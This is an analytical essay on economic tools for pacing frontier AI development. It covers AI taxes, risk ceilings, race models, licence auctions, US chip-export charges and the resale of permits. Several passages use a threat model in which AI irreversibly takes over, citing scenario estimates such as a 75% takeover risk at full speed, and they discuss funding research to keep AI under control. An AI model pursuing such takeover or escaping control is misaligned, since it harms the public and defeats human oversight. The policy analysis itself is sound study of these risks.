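The best-developed AI tax proposal is meant to replace taxes on wages that people no longer earn, rather than to limit dangerous development. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on sales of tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, by which AI companies bill their customers. Under a 10% tax, a company that sold $1 worth of tokens would owe the government 10 cents. Only sales to final customers would be taxed. Used to limit dangerous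 development, the tax would miss most of the relevant activity, because a developer sells nothing when it trains a model or uses its own models to do AI research. A tax on FLOP could cover both. The paper rates a FLOP tax lower because it poses a higher risk to innovation, but a government that wants to slow frontier development may want that effect.

Taxes have a large political advantage in the United States. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that Congress can pass a tax bill by a simple majority, while opponents can block most other bills unless a supermajority supports them. Tax offices also already know how to audit companies. However, Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move the taxed activity abroad, and that it is hard to define which computing counts as AI.

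Sammet and Wale, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed a tax aimed directly at dangerous models. It would depend on the amount of training data multiplied by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In their illustration, training ChatGPT would have incurred a tax of $1 billion, about 200 times the cost of the training run. They also considered a steeper formula that would barely tax small models and make dangerous ones unaffordable, but it would work only if the government knew how large a dangerous model is. If the tax on such a model were $1 trillion and someone found a way to build it with half the parameters, a proportional tax would fall to $500 billion, which would still stop everyone. A steep tax might fall by a factor of a million, to $1 million. The designer of a tax, like the designer of a cap, does not know how large a dangerous model is.

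One reader of the proposal objected that carbon taxes work because a thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much harm as one, whereas in AI the first company to pass the frontier creates most of the danger and those that later build similar models add little. Since perhaps fewer than five companies could do that, the reader would rather require them to get formal permission. This seems right for catastrophic risk, because a company that expects to dominate an enormous market might simply pay the tax and go ahead. Guerreiro and colleagues found in 2023 that taxes also fall short when developers disagree about the risk (cited in Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

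*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary variant in which a broker would help labs share computing power or data. The broker would charge a fee equal to the expected harm from speeding up the race and spend the money on research into keeping AI under control. Kapelko proves that the scheme stops working if too much of that research also makes models more capable.

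### A ceiling on risk

Compute is only a proxy for risk, so a regulator might limit risk directly. A ceiling on risk is the last and most ambitious of four options in the AI Futures Project's pacing proposal. The government would start with a temporary pause, then adopt one of two intermediate rules and work towards the ceiling.

One intermediate rule would require each company to use minimum shares of its compute for outside customers and safety research. If these were 70% and 25%, for example, 5% would be left for making models more capable. The company would have to publish the results of its safety research and most of the code, so if it disguised capability work as safety work, it would be giving that work away to its competitors. The other intermediate rule would let companies use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

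Under the ceiling, no company could create a risk of existential catastrophe above a set level, for example 1% a month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for the coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. In the proposal's worked example, AI takes 18 months at full speed to get from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at almost every mental task. The chance that AI irreversibly takes over during that time is 75%, and the ceiling reduces it to about 40%. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, their combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months.

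These numbers are the proposers' judgments, and they admit that the ceiling is enormously high. American aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the outcome would be far worse.

A limit on risk encourages precautions that a limit on compute does not. A developer could stay under a risk limit by withdrawing a model caught misbehaving, or by choosing a safer algorithm even if it uses ten times the compute. But because compliance depends on the assessors' judgment, the developer will press them to find its models safe. A hostile government could also use a subjective assessment to punish one company, which is harder to do with a compute limit that applies equally to all.

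It would be almost impossible to tell which assessors were good. Suppose one puts a company's risk of causing a catastrophe at 0.5% a month and another puts it at 2%. The chance of a year without catastrophe is 94% if the first is right and 78% if the second is, so a quiet year would be very little help in deciding which to believe. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that AI forecasters read each lab's code and research notes and predict specific events, such as a biological disaster, over periods of one to twelve months. Using several independent forecasters would at least reveal disagreement. But they could build a track record only on milder, more frequent events, and might still be wrong about the rare ones.

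### What a ceiling and a deadline can promise together

A government that slows its own developers will want to limit the delay as well as the danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether it can promise both limits. He builds a model around the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which a single lab divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Some of the danger comes from having a powerful AI system in use and grows every month, and the rest comes from each step up in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both kinds of danger.

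Without any safety research, the most advanced model in this scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety knowledge has to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all compute goes to safety, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months. The deadline is at 30 months, which allows 12 months of delay beyond the 18 months that development takes at full speed.

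The result depends on how productive safety research is. If it were half as productive as Gan assumes, the lab would need more than 34 months, and the government couldn't keep both promises. It can keep both only if the research is at least 57% as productive as assumed, and at 57% the lab would have no compute left for developing the model.

Gan proposes that the lab do only safety research at first and then follow the original development path. Because the lab's compute quadruples every year in the model, starting development a year late means that full speed takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, which leaves more for safety. In the model, this keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least about 21% more productive than the bare minimum. At exactly that productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose all of the first two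 years' services, or 13% of what they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version that customers lose least from needs only 7.5 months of safety research at the start, and they lose 4.1%.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan fitted the figure to the AI Futures Project's guess that a ceiling would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The 8% is therefore the result of a scenario, not a forecast. The model does show what a regulator would need to know. It also extends Weitzman's comparison, because minimum compute shares fix the dates and let the risk vary, whereas under a ceiling the dates can slip to keep the risk fixed. A regulator that fears a foreign rival may prefer to let the risk vary, and one that fears its own developers' models will prefer to let the dates slip.

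### Fewer competitors

A government could also limit the number of licences and let each holder use as much compute as it liked. The main argument for this comes from models of races between developers, in which each cuts corners because another might finish first.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known of these models, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Each team has some level of skill and decides once how much care to take. Care slows a team down, and the team with the highest skill minus care wins and builds the AI. The chance of disaster depends only on how careful the winner was. In the simplest version, no team knows its own skill or anyone else's, and each chooses a level of care

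s = μ / (n × e)

up to a maximum of 1, which is perfectly safe. Here n is the number of teams, μ is how widely skill varies, and e is how much a team minds losing, on a scale where 1 is as bad as a disaster. Suppose μ is 1 and e is 0.5. Two teams would take full care. With four teams the chance of disaster is 50%, and with eight it is 75%.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a model where firms choose once how to divide resources between speed and safety. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, they find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. Both models are theoretical, and neither uses data from AI companies.

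*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. If the risk is low, the firms always race. If it is high, racing can't last, and the leader eventually pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

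Suppose the risk of disaster is constant, and two firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety research. Slowing down together lowers their growth by 5 points, so they gain from it only if racing carries a disaster risk of more than 5% a year. Because the firms count only their own lost profits, they would go on racing at a risk of 3% a year, although the public might find that intolerable. A limit set by the state would matter most in such cases.

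The two models give opposite results on whether developers are more careful when they know one another's capabilities. Armstrong and his co-authors find that teams take less care when they know one another's skill, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The difference seems to arise because teams in the first model decide only once and can't respond to what they learn, while firms in the second are in a continuing race and can slow down when they see that the other has. AI companies behave more like the firms in the second model, so a licence that made developers disclose their internal models could help even without a cap.

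In Gan's race model, three labs each choose what share of compute to spend on capability research. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. If the labs race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the risk would be 4.1%.

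Labs in this model race because they want the prize and because they ignore most of the harm they might do to the others. Gan attributes about 65% of the extra risk to the prize if the full-speed risk is 75%, or 44% if it is 25%. These are averages, since the split depends on which motive one removes first. Much of the race would therefore continue even if a tax or liability made each lab pay for the harm.

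Adding labs makes each one race harder, but the contest is already intense with three. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down too, but by less. This suggests a common limit on speed would slow the race more than a modest cut in the number of licences. Such a cut would also give the remaining holders more market power. Voluntary audits such as those in the White House Accord don't slow the race in the model, because every lab still has as much to gain from speed.

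The 69-month figure comes from a calibrated scenario, not a measurement. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces that result.

Limited evidence from real people suggests that a small number of licences wouldn't guarantee caution if one holder was clearly losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. However, they were playing a simple game, not running companies.

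### Better algorithms and a fixed cap

A cap on compute weakens as algorithms improve, just as a licensing threshold does. Salvador's figures imply that efficiency nearly triples each year. If it exactly triples, a cap of 10^27 FLOP buys after two years what 9 × 10^27 would have bought at the start. To keep the same effect, the regulator would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year:

| Years after the start | What a fixed cap of 10^27 FLOP is worth, in FLOP at the start | A falling cap with constant effect |
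|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 8 | 6.6 × 10^30 | 1.5 × 10^23 |

By comparison, Europe's carbon cap currently falls by about 4% of its original level each year. A cap that fell by two thirds a year would outlaw models that were legal when their developers planned them. After eight years it would also apply to very small operators, because a hundred H100 chips could reach the limit in under three weeks.

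Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposes a fixed starting point in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. No model could use more than 10^27 FLOP in total, counting both training and operation, or run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. About 100,000 H100 chips could run at that speed, and they would reach the total in just under four months. Because the limits apply to each model, they don't restrict the number of models or the industry's total compute. They do address the risk, left open by trading, that one developer buys enough permits for a single enormous run.

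Aguirre calls both limits "adjustable as appropriate" and accepts that better algorithms may require lower limits. He cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He writes that a compute limit would not be useful for very long if frontier models improved at that rate. His plan is best understood as a way to gain time, and he supplements it with strict liability and licences based on safety cases.

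Whether to tighten or loosen the limit is also less clear than the arithmetic suggests. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) says a regulator should raise its threshold if models above it prove fairly harmless. It also reports that improvements made after the main training run can match the effect of a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and a cap on that run would miss them. The paper recommends using compute as a first filter to find models that need closer study, and advises against using it alone to decide what a developer must do. A hard cap does rely on compute alone, but a regulator might accept that if it thought the closer study would come too late.

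A limit on capability wouldn't weaken in this way, because a developer that found a better algorithm would just reach the limit sooner. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass common limits until they can monitor AI better. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, the limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, though he gave no figure. But later training can make a model much better at reasoning while barely improving its perplexity, so the limits would need other measures too. Officials also can't measure a capability until the model has it, whereas they can count compute before training starts.

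### Rivals abroad

The main objection to any tight limit is that it binds only developers within the regulator's jurisdiction. If the United States halves its developers' compute and China doesn't, the most dangerous models may still appear, a little later and in another country. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that governments may be reluctant to adopt safety measures that slow their own developers if they think other countries won't do the same. Taxes have a similar problem, because a developer could rent servers in a more permissive country, as a commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal noted. A token tax avoids some of this problem because the government collects it where the customers are.

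The AI Futures Project replies that a limit on American developers would slow Chinese ones as well. Chinese companies learn partly by distillation, training their own models on the output of better ones, and, according to the proposal, will probably also steal algorithms and models. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy. According to Gan, the project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. The 12-month deadline in his model comes from that estimate. If Chinese progress is instead mostly independent of American progress, the allowance shrinks to the lead of four to eight months.

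Others would first extend the American lead over China. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, but also supported restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and improving protection against theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want to extend the lead to gain time. They would set thresholds in advance for dangerous automation of AI research, and move companies' resources to safer work only if a threshold was crossed. They remain unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. These measures might gain some months, but they also give China a reason to see American talk of restraint as a way of staying ahead, which could make a later agreement harder to reach.

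An agreement would remove the objection if both sides kept to it. Aguirre considers one between the United States and China essential, and thinks it could feasibly be enforced because almost all advanced chips depend on a handful of companies. The AI Futures Project's Plan A depends on such a deal. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Until a deal was reached, the project would tighten its domestic risk target if China regulated and relax it if China sped up.

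This objection matters more the slower the right pace is. In Gan's scenario, the pace that best serves the three labs is 51 months slower than the race. Under the estimate about China, the United States could safely take less than a quarter of that delay alone and would need China's agreement for the rest.

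## Giving out the first licences by grant, lottery or auction

Once a regulator has fixed the number of licences or permits, it must decide who gets them first. Montgomery proved that in a competitive permit market this decision affects only how wealth is distributed. But when there are few licences and few developers, it may largely determine who builds frontier models.

### Free grants

The simplest method is to give the licences to companies already in the business, in proportion to their size. Bornstein and Bedi would do this with inference permits. The large emissions markets also began this way, because established firms resist a cap less if their permits are free.

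Customers don't benefit when companies receive permits free. In the early years of Europe's carbon market, power companies received almost all their permits free. But using a permit meant giving up the chance to sell it, so the companies raised electricity prices much as if they had bought the permits. Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen estimated in 2006 that German and Dutch power companies passed on 60–100% of the permits' value to their customers. A developer with free compute permits would probably raise its prices in the same way.

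A grant based on past size also gives companies a reason to grow faster before the cap begins, even though the cap is meant to slow them down. In the two-lab example, suppose the regulator announces that next year's compute will determine how it divides the 14 permits. If both labs use 10 units that year, each gets 7 permits. If the second lab uses 15 units instead, it gets 8.4. The lab loses 12.5 on the 5 extra units, but the 1.4 extra permits are worth 5.6 a year at a price of 4, so it comes out ahead if the allocation lasts three years. The regulator can prevent this by basing the grant on a year that has already ended, though a company founded since then would get nothing.

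### How the United States gave out radio spectrum

American officials have tried four ways of handing out radio spectrum, the frequencies that carry broadcasts and mobile calls. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, dates them as follows:

| Period | Method | What won a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1912–27 | First come, first served | Using the frequency first |
| 1927–84 | Comparative hearings | Persuading officials |
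| 1984–94 | Lotteries (hearings for broadcasters) | Applying, and luck |
| From 1994 | Auctions (at first, still hearings for broadcasters) | Offering the most money |

In a comparative hearing, officials ranked the competing applicants by how well each would serve the public interest. The licence was free, and the winner accepted public duties in return. Milgrom, whom Penn State's *FCC Spectrum Auction Data* quotes, called the process "hardly objective", with lawyers and lobbyists arguing over whose client most deserved a valuable gift. Kwerel and Strack (2001), in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, point out that money spent on lawyers is largely wasted, whereas the government can spend or return what it collects in an auction. (Both worked for the FCC, which by then had been running auctions for six years.)

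Hazlett thinks hearings lasted so long partly because they gave officials influence over what stations broadcast, which the First Amendment prevented them from controlling directly. Awarding AI licences through hearings would create a similar temptation, because a developer hoping to win one would be careful about how its chatbot discussed the government.

Leo Herzel, a student, proposed auctions in a law review in 1951, but Coase (1959) made the best-known argument for them in *The Federal Communications Commission*. Frequencies are scarce, but so is land, which is sold without hearings to decide who may buy it. He argued that if the law defined each owner's rights clearly enough to deal with interference, charging a price would move frequencies to whoever could make the best use of them. When Coase presented the idea to the FCC that year, a commissioner asked him whether it was all a big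 joke. From the 1970s, administrations of both parties regularly asked Congress for the power to charge for licences, and Congress refused.

Congress allowed lotteries in 1981, when the FCC was facing hearings for more than 1,400 mobile-phone licences. Entrants had to show that they could build and run a network, so some firms began to mass-produce the paperwork. Nearly 400,000 applications arrived, or about 280 for each licence. Hazlett puts the waste at between $500 million and $1 billion, or $1,250 to $2,500 per application. In 1989 a group of dentists won the licence for Cape Cod and sold it to a telephone company for $41 million. A lottery for AI licences would attract similar entrants unless the regulator first checked that each could train a frontier model, and very few would pass that check.

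Congress authorised auctions in 1993. The first, for ten nationwide paging licences, opened on 25 July 1994 and ended four days later, after 47 rounds, with winning bids totalling $617 million. By early 2001 the FCC had held 32 auctions and raised more than $32 billion, according to Kwerel and Strack. The total has since passed $233 billion, according to *Spectrum Auctions*, a reference page on Progress.org.

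Some auctions were also expensive failures. In one that ended in May 1996, the FCC offered small businesses generous credit. The winning bids came to more than $9 billion, and some of the winners then declared bankruptcy. A bidder that can pay later has a reason to bid too much. Suppose a licence has an equal chance of being worth 200 or nothing. A bidder that must pay at once would offer at most 100. One that can go bankrupt may offer 150, because it gains 50 if the licence is worth 200 and defaults if it is worth nothing. NextWave, the largest winner, fought for its licences in court until 2003, when the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC couldn't cancel them for non-payment. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by requiring full payment before it issues the licence.

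In the next large auction, which closed in January 1997, some companies used the last digits of their bids to give the code numbers of other markets, telling rivals where to stop competing. Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz later found that the few companies that often signalled this way won more than 40% of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it. Five to ten frontier developers, who know one another well, would find it even easier to coordinate.

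That auction raised $2.5 billion for 30 megahertz of spectrum. Three months later, the FCC sold another 30 megahertz for $13.6 million, partly because strict limits on interference made it hard to use for mobile phones. Conditions on a licence lower its price, so a government that wants revenue from AI licences has a reason to keep their safety conditions light.

### Why the highest bidder can be the wrong developer

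Kwerel and Strack's main argument for auctions is that the company willing to pay most is usually the one best able to serve customers. They leave radio interference out of the comparison because the FCC has to prevent it however it assigns licences. If a government auctioned AI licences without similarly effective safety rules, it would have to take harm to third parties into account, and the argument might then fail.

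Suppose the state auctions one licence between two developers, and each expects to earn 100 from it before paying for safety. The careless developer would spend 5 on safety and cause expected external harm of 60. The careful one would spend 30 and cause expected harm of 10. Because it spends less on safety, the careless developer can bid up to 95, while the careful one can bid only up to 70, so the careless developer wins once the price passes 70. If the 100 also measures the benefit to society, the licence has a net value to society of 35 if the careless developer holds it (100 − 5 − 60) and 60 if the careful one does (100 − 30 − 10).

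Liability can reverse the result. If the winner had to pay for all the harm it caused, the careless developer could bid only 35 and the careful one 60. The careless developer would also have a reason to become more careful, because spending 25 more on safety would save it 50 in damages. The careful developer would still win under partial liability, as long as it covered more than half of the harm.

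A judgment-proof developer may not reach that level. Suppose the harm comes from a single kind of disaster that would cost 6,000. The careless developer has a 1 in 100 chance of causing it, and the careful one has a 1 in 600 chance. If each has assets of 1,000, it can pay for only a sixth of the damage. The careless developer can then bid 85 and the careful one about 68, so the careless one wins again.

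Alternatively, the regulator can estimate each developer's expected harm in advance, subtract it from the developer's bid and give the licence to the developer with the highest score. The careless developer's best score is 95 − 60 = 35. The careful developer beats that with any bid above 45, which it can easily afford.

| | Plain auction | Full liability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | Careless | Careful | Careful |
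| Price of the licence | 70 | 35 | 45 |
| Winner's profit | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Harm without compensation | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Revenue minus that harm | 10 | 35 | 35 |

The plain auction raises the most money for the treasury but leaves the public worst off, so a finance ministry that judged the designs by their proceeds would choose the wrong one.

Liability doesn't require a forecast, but the state has to trace the harm to the developer and collect the money afterwards. To use a score, the regulator must forecast the harm before it happens. The forecast can be fairly rough. The true difference in harm between the two developers is 50, and the careful one wins as long as the regulator estimates the difference at more than 25. But the careless developer would win if it persuaded the assessors to put its harm at 34 instead of 60.

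*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes a way to get such forecasts without relying on the regulator's staff. Every developer above a compute threshold would pay the government a risk-based fee for each training run, and the government would cover the developer's liability for disasters that no insurer could pay for. The fee could also correct the bids in an auction. If the careless developer expected to pay a fee of 60 and the careful one a fee of 10, they would bid the same as under full liability, and the government would have the money before any disaster.

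Trout would get the risk estimates from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. Experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of the experts call a risk high when the group predicted 20%, those who called it high earn more. In theory, an expert who believes most others are honest does best by being honest too.

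Developers would still want to understate the risk to reduce their fees. Trout would therefore ignore a developer's own answer when setting its fee, make sure most respondents were independent, and fine collusion heavily. These precautions might keep the answers honest, but experts may still know very little about a kind of disaster that has never happened.

A fee that doesn't reflect most of the risk also has little effect on safety. The American government used to charge nuclear operators for similar protection according to the maximum power of each plant, so running a plant more safely did not lower the fee.

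### Bidding with promises

Companies can also bid with something other than money. In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), the economist Harold Demsetz argued that when one company can supply a service more cheaply than two, a town can still avoid monopoly prices by having companies compete for the franchise and giving it to the one that offers residents the lowest price. Developers competing for an AI licence might offer more safety spending, access for outside researchers or lower prices for hospitals. The public would receive some of the licence rent through these benefits instead of as cash.

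Oliver Williamson replied in 1976 with the example of cable television in Oakland, California. Focus Cable won the city's franchise in 1970 by offering basic service for $1.70 a month, when the next-lowest bid was $3.48. Construction ran late, costs rose and fewer households subscribed than the company had expected. Focus asked for easier terms, and the city agreed to many of them because replacing a company that had already laid cable would have been slow and expensive. Such contests can favour the bidder most confident of renegotiating later.

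Oakland is only one city, and in a 1989 study of cable franchise renewals, Mark Zupan found little sign that operators had exploited their position. José Luis Guasch found more support for Williamson in a 2004 study of over 1,000 contracts for roads, water and other services in Latin America and the Caribbean. The parties had renegotiated about 30% of the contracts overall and roughly three quarters of the water contracts, on average just over two years after the award.

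An AI developer would be in a strong position to renegotiate. Suppose it wins a licence by promising to spend 30 on safety, and reports a year later that foreign rivals are catching up and it can afford only 10. If it is one of three licence holders and the armed forces use its models, the government will find it hard to refuse. The terms would also be harder to write than Oakland's, because nobody can specify today which tests a model should pass in three years. It would help to require a large deposit that the developer forfeits if it breaks its promises, but only for promises a court could check.

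### Competing on compliance

In some auctions, developers bid by doing safety work before the award, which leaves them less to renegotiate. Bornstein, Che and colleagues propose one in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The regulator announces a minimum level of compliance and a deadline. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model compliant, then submits the model. The regulator blocks every model below the minimum and approves the rest. It then pairs the approved models at random and gives a reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval, to the developer of the more compliant model in each pair.

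Economists call this an all-pay auction because the losers also pay their bids. A developer that spent $10 million on safety training can't get it back if the regulator rejects its model or a rival wins the reward. Approvals are unlimited, so developers compete only for the reward.

Without a reward, each developer would spend just enough to reach the minimum, or not apply at all. With one, a developer that takes part does best by spending

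b = p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

where p is the cost of reaching the minimum and v is what the reward is worth to that developer. F(v) is the share of competitors to whom the reward is worth less than v. When every developer follows this rule, none of them can gain by departing from it, which makes it an equilibrium.

Suppose reaching the minimum costs 30, every developer takes part, and the reward's value to each developer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. The formula becomes b = 30 + v²/40. A developer that values the reward at 10 spends 32.5, and one that values it at 20 spends 40. Average spending is about 33.3, or 11% above the cost of reaching the minimum.

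Bornstein and colleagues claim that their design raises compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with a rule that sets only a minimum. They calculated both figures from the model, using assumed distributions of what approval and the reward are worth to developers. The compliance figure is extra spending on compliance, not a measured improvement in safety. The participation figure is the increase in the share of developers that would profit from taking part, and it disappears when compliance is nearly free or extremely expensive. They also simulated 100,000 auctions, in which developers lost by departing from the formula. The simulation checks the mathematics but isn't evidence about how companies behave.

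Their only experiment with real models tested the assumption that compliance costs money. They trained image classifiers to identify gender from photographs of faces, and the results became fairer across races as they raised the minority share of the training pictures from 5% to 50%. This supports the assumption for one kind of fairness. The regulator would still need a single scale for ranking models, like the percentage of particles a face mask filters out, and no such scale exists for catastrophic risk.

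The reward would also have to be very large. In the calculations, it makes up a quarter of a developer's potential gain on average. If approval were worth $3 billion to Google, an example the paper uses, a reward on that scale would be worth $1 billion. The paper also mentions tax credits of $10,000, which would be too small to influence Google. Faster approval might be worth enough and would cost the treasury nothing, but it would reward safety by letting developers move faster in a race that the regulator presumably wants to slow down.

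### Paying for permission to export chips

The US government has already charged for one kind of AI permission, the export licences that American companies need to sell advanced chips to China. It set the price by negotiation rather than auction. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay 15% of their revenue from certain Chinese sales, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell its much more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and that the government would take 25%.

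The Commerce Department set further conditions in January 2026, which Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists:

- exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers;
- shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships to customers in the United States;
- Chinese buyers must follow screening procedures;
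- an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

The 15% arrangement was open to two serious legal objections. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application. The government could answer that the companies had agreed to pay, although they couldn't make the sales without doing so.

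Dawn's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* explains that the 25% charge is collected as an import duty. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, incur the duty on arrival and then go on to China. This is probably easier to defend, though a critic can still call it an export tax, since the chips enter the country only on their way to China. In the 1970s, Hazlett recounts, courts made the FCC refund licence fees that Congress hadn't authorised. But somebody has to sue first, and Nvidia had little reason to challenge a deal it had wanted.

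The charge is a poor way to price risk because a chip for a video app incurs the same 25% as one for a company with military connections. The government therefore relies on the other conditions to keep chips from dangerous buyers. Eric Hirschhorn, a senior Commerce official under President Obama, thinks it is "a terrible mistake" to give up security for trade advantages.

The charge also gives the government a financial interest in approving applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the head of the export-control bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Revenue may not have been the reason, because Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the sales for months. Case-by-case decisions reward lobbying whether or not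 there is a charge.

The US government approved ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips, but China restricted imports because it wanted Chinese companies to use domestic chips. In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first limited deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August. Each buyer's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

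Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If the duty applied to the full price of every chip, the US government collected about $600 million. On 17 November the company announced that it had stopped these shipments but didn't explain why. Around 600,000 H200 chips were then in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

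## Resale, hoarding and concentration of licences

If the law allows resale, a licence holder compares the profit from using its licence with the price someone else would pay, and may sell. The regulator then has less control over who ends up with the licence.

The AI permit schemes of Christoph, Bornstein and Bedi, and Plan A all borrow the idea of resale from emissions markets. Growiec and colleagues point out that under Plan A a small group would still own the computing hardware and robots, even though the public would share the proceeds. The comparisons below with taxis, fisheries and self-assessed licences come from economists who were not writing about AI.

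### What resale is good for

Resale can correct a bad first allocation. A group of dentists won the Cape Cod mobile-phone licence in a lottery and sold it to a telephone company, which could run the network better than they could.

Resale also lets a company be paid to leave a race. Suppose there are three licences, and the weakest holder expects to earn $2 billion by carrying on. A newcomer with a better product expects to earn $5 billion if it gets a licence. If the newcomer buys the licence for $3.5 billion, each company is $1.5 billion better off. The weakest company might otherwise have cut corners to catch up, as people who fell behind tended to do in the race experiment.

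After this sale, three companies are still in the race. The number falls only if an existing holder buys the licence and leaves it unused. That holder may well outbid the newcomer, because having one fewer competitor could be worth $6 billion to it. Sales of this kind do the most to calm a race, but they also concentrate the industry.

Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang (2017), in *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses*, point out that Coase rejected the idea that bargaining in real markets brings every licence to its best use, whoever holds it first, though economists sometimes credit him with that view. They describe two common failures. Some holders hoard licences they don't plan to use, either to block competitors or to charge future innovators. Others hold out for an extortionate price when a buyer needs several licences at once. If a developer needed permits from four rivals for one large training run,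 each rival could demand most of the developer's expected profit.

### Buyers nobody has examined

If a developer licensed under ControlAI's proposal could sell its licence freely, the buyer would not have passed any test. Even an honest buyer might have different staff, customers and data centres, so the seller's safety case would no longer describe how the model was being used.

American broadcasting law requires the FCC's consent before a licence changes hands. The FCC may judge only the proposed buyer, and may not consider whether someone else would serve the public better. An AI regulator under the same rules could reject a dangerous buyer, but couldn't turn down an acceptable one because a safer buyer was available.

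Compute permits are easier to transfer, because the regulator can approve developers separately and let them trade only amounts of compute. Risk weights would still apply after a sale. If a developer with a weight of 1 sold 15 permits to one with a weight of 1.5, they would cover only 10 units of the buyer's compute.

A company that can't buy a licence can try to buy the company that holds it. Broadcasting law therefore also requires consent for a change of control. However, approving a merger on conditions is risky if the conditions depend on a third company. When T-Mobile bought Sprint in 2020, it acquired Sprint's spectrum, and the United States went from four national mobile carriers to three. The Justice Department had made the companies help Dish, a satellite television firm, become a new fourth carrier. In 2025, while the FCC was questioning whether Dish's parent company was using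 its spectrum properly, the parent agreed to sell about $40 billion of licences to AT&T and SpaceX.

Even a rule on changes of control would miss some deals that move much of the ability to build a frontier model from one company to another. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid to use its models, but didn't buy the company. A rule that covered only transfers of licences and shares would not apply to a deal like this.

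### Buying permits to influence the price

Montgomery's result no longer holds if one developer is large enough to influence the permit price. Hahn (1982) analyses this case in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, assuming all other firms take the price as given.

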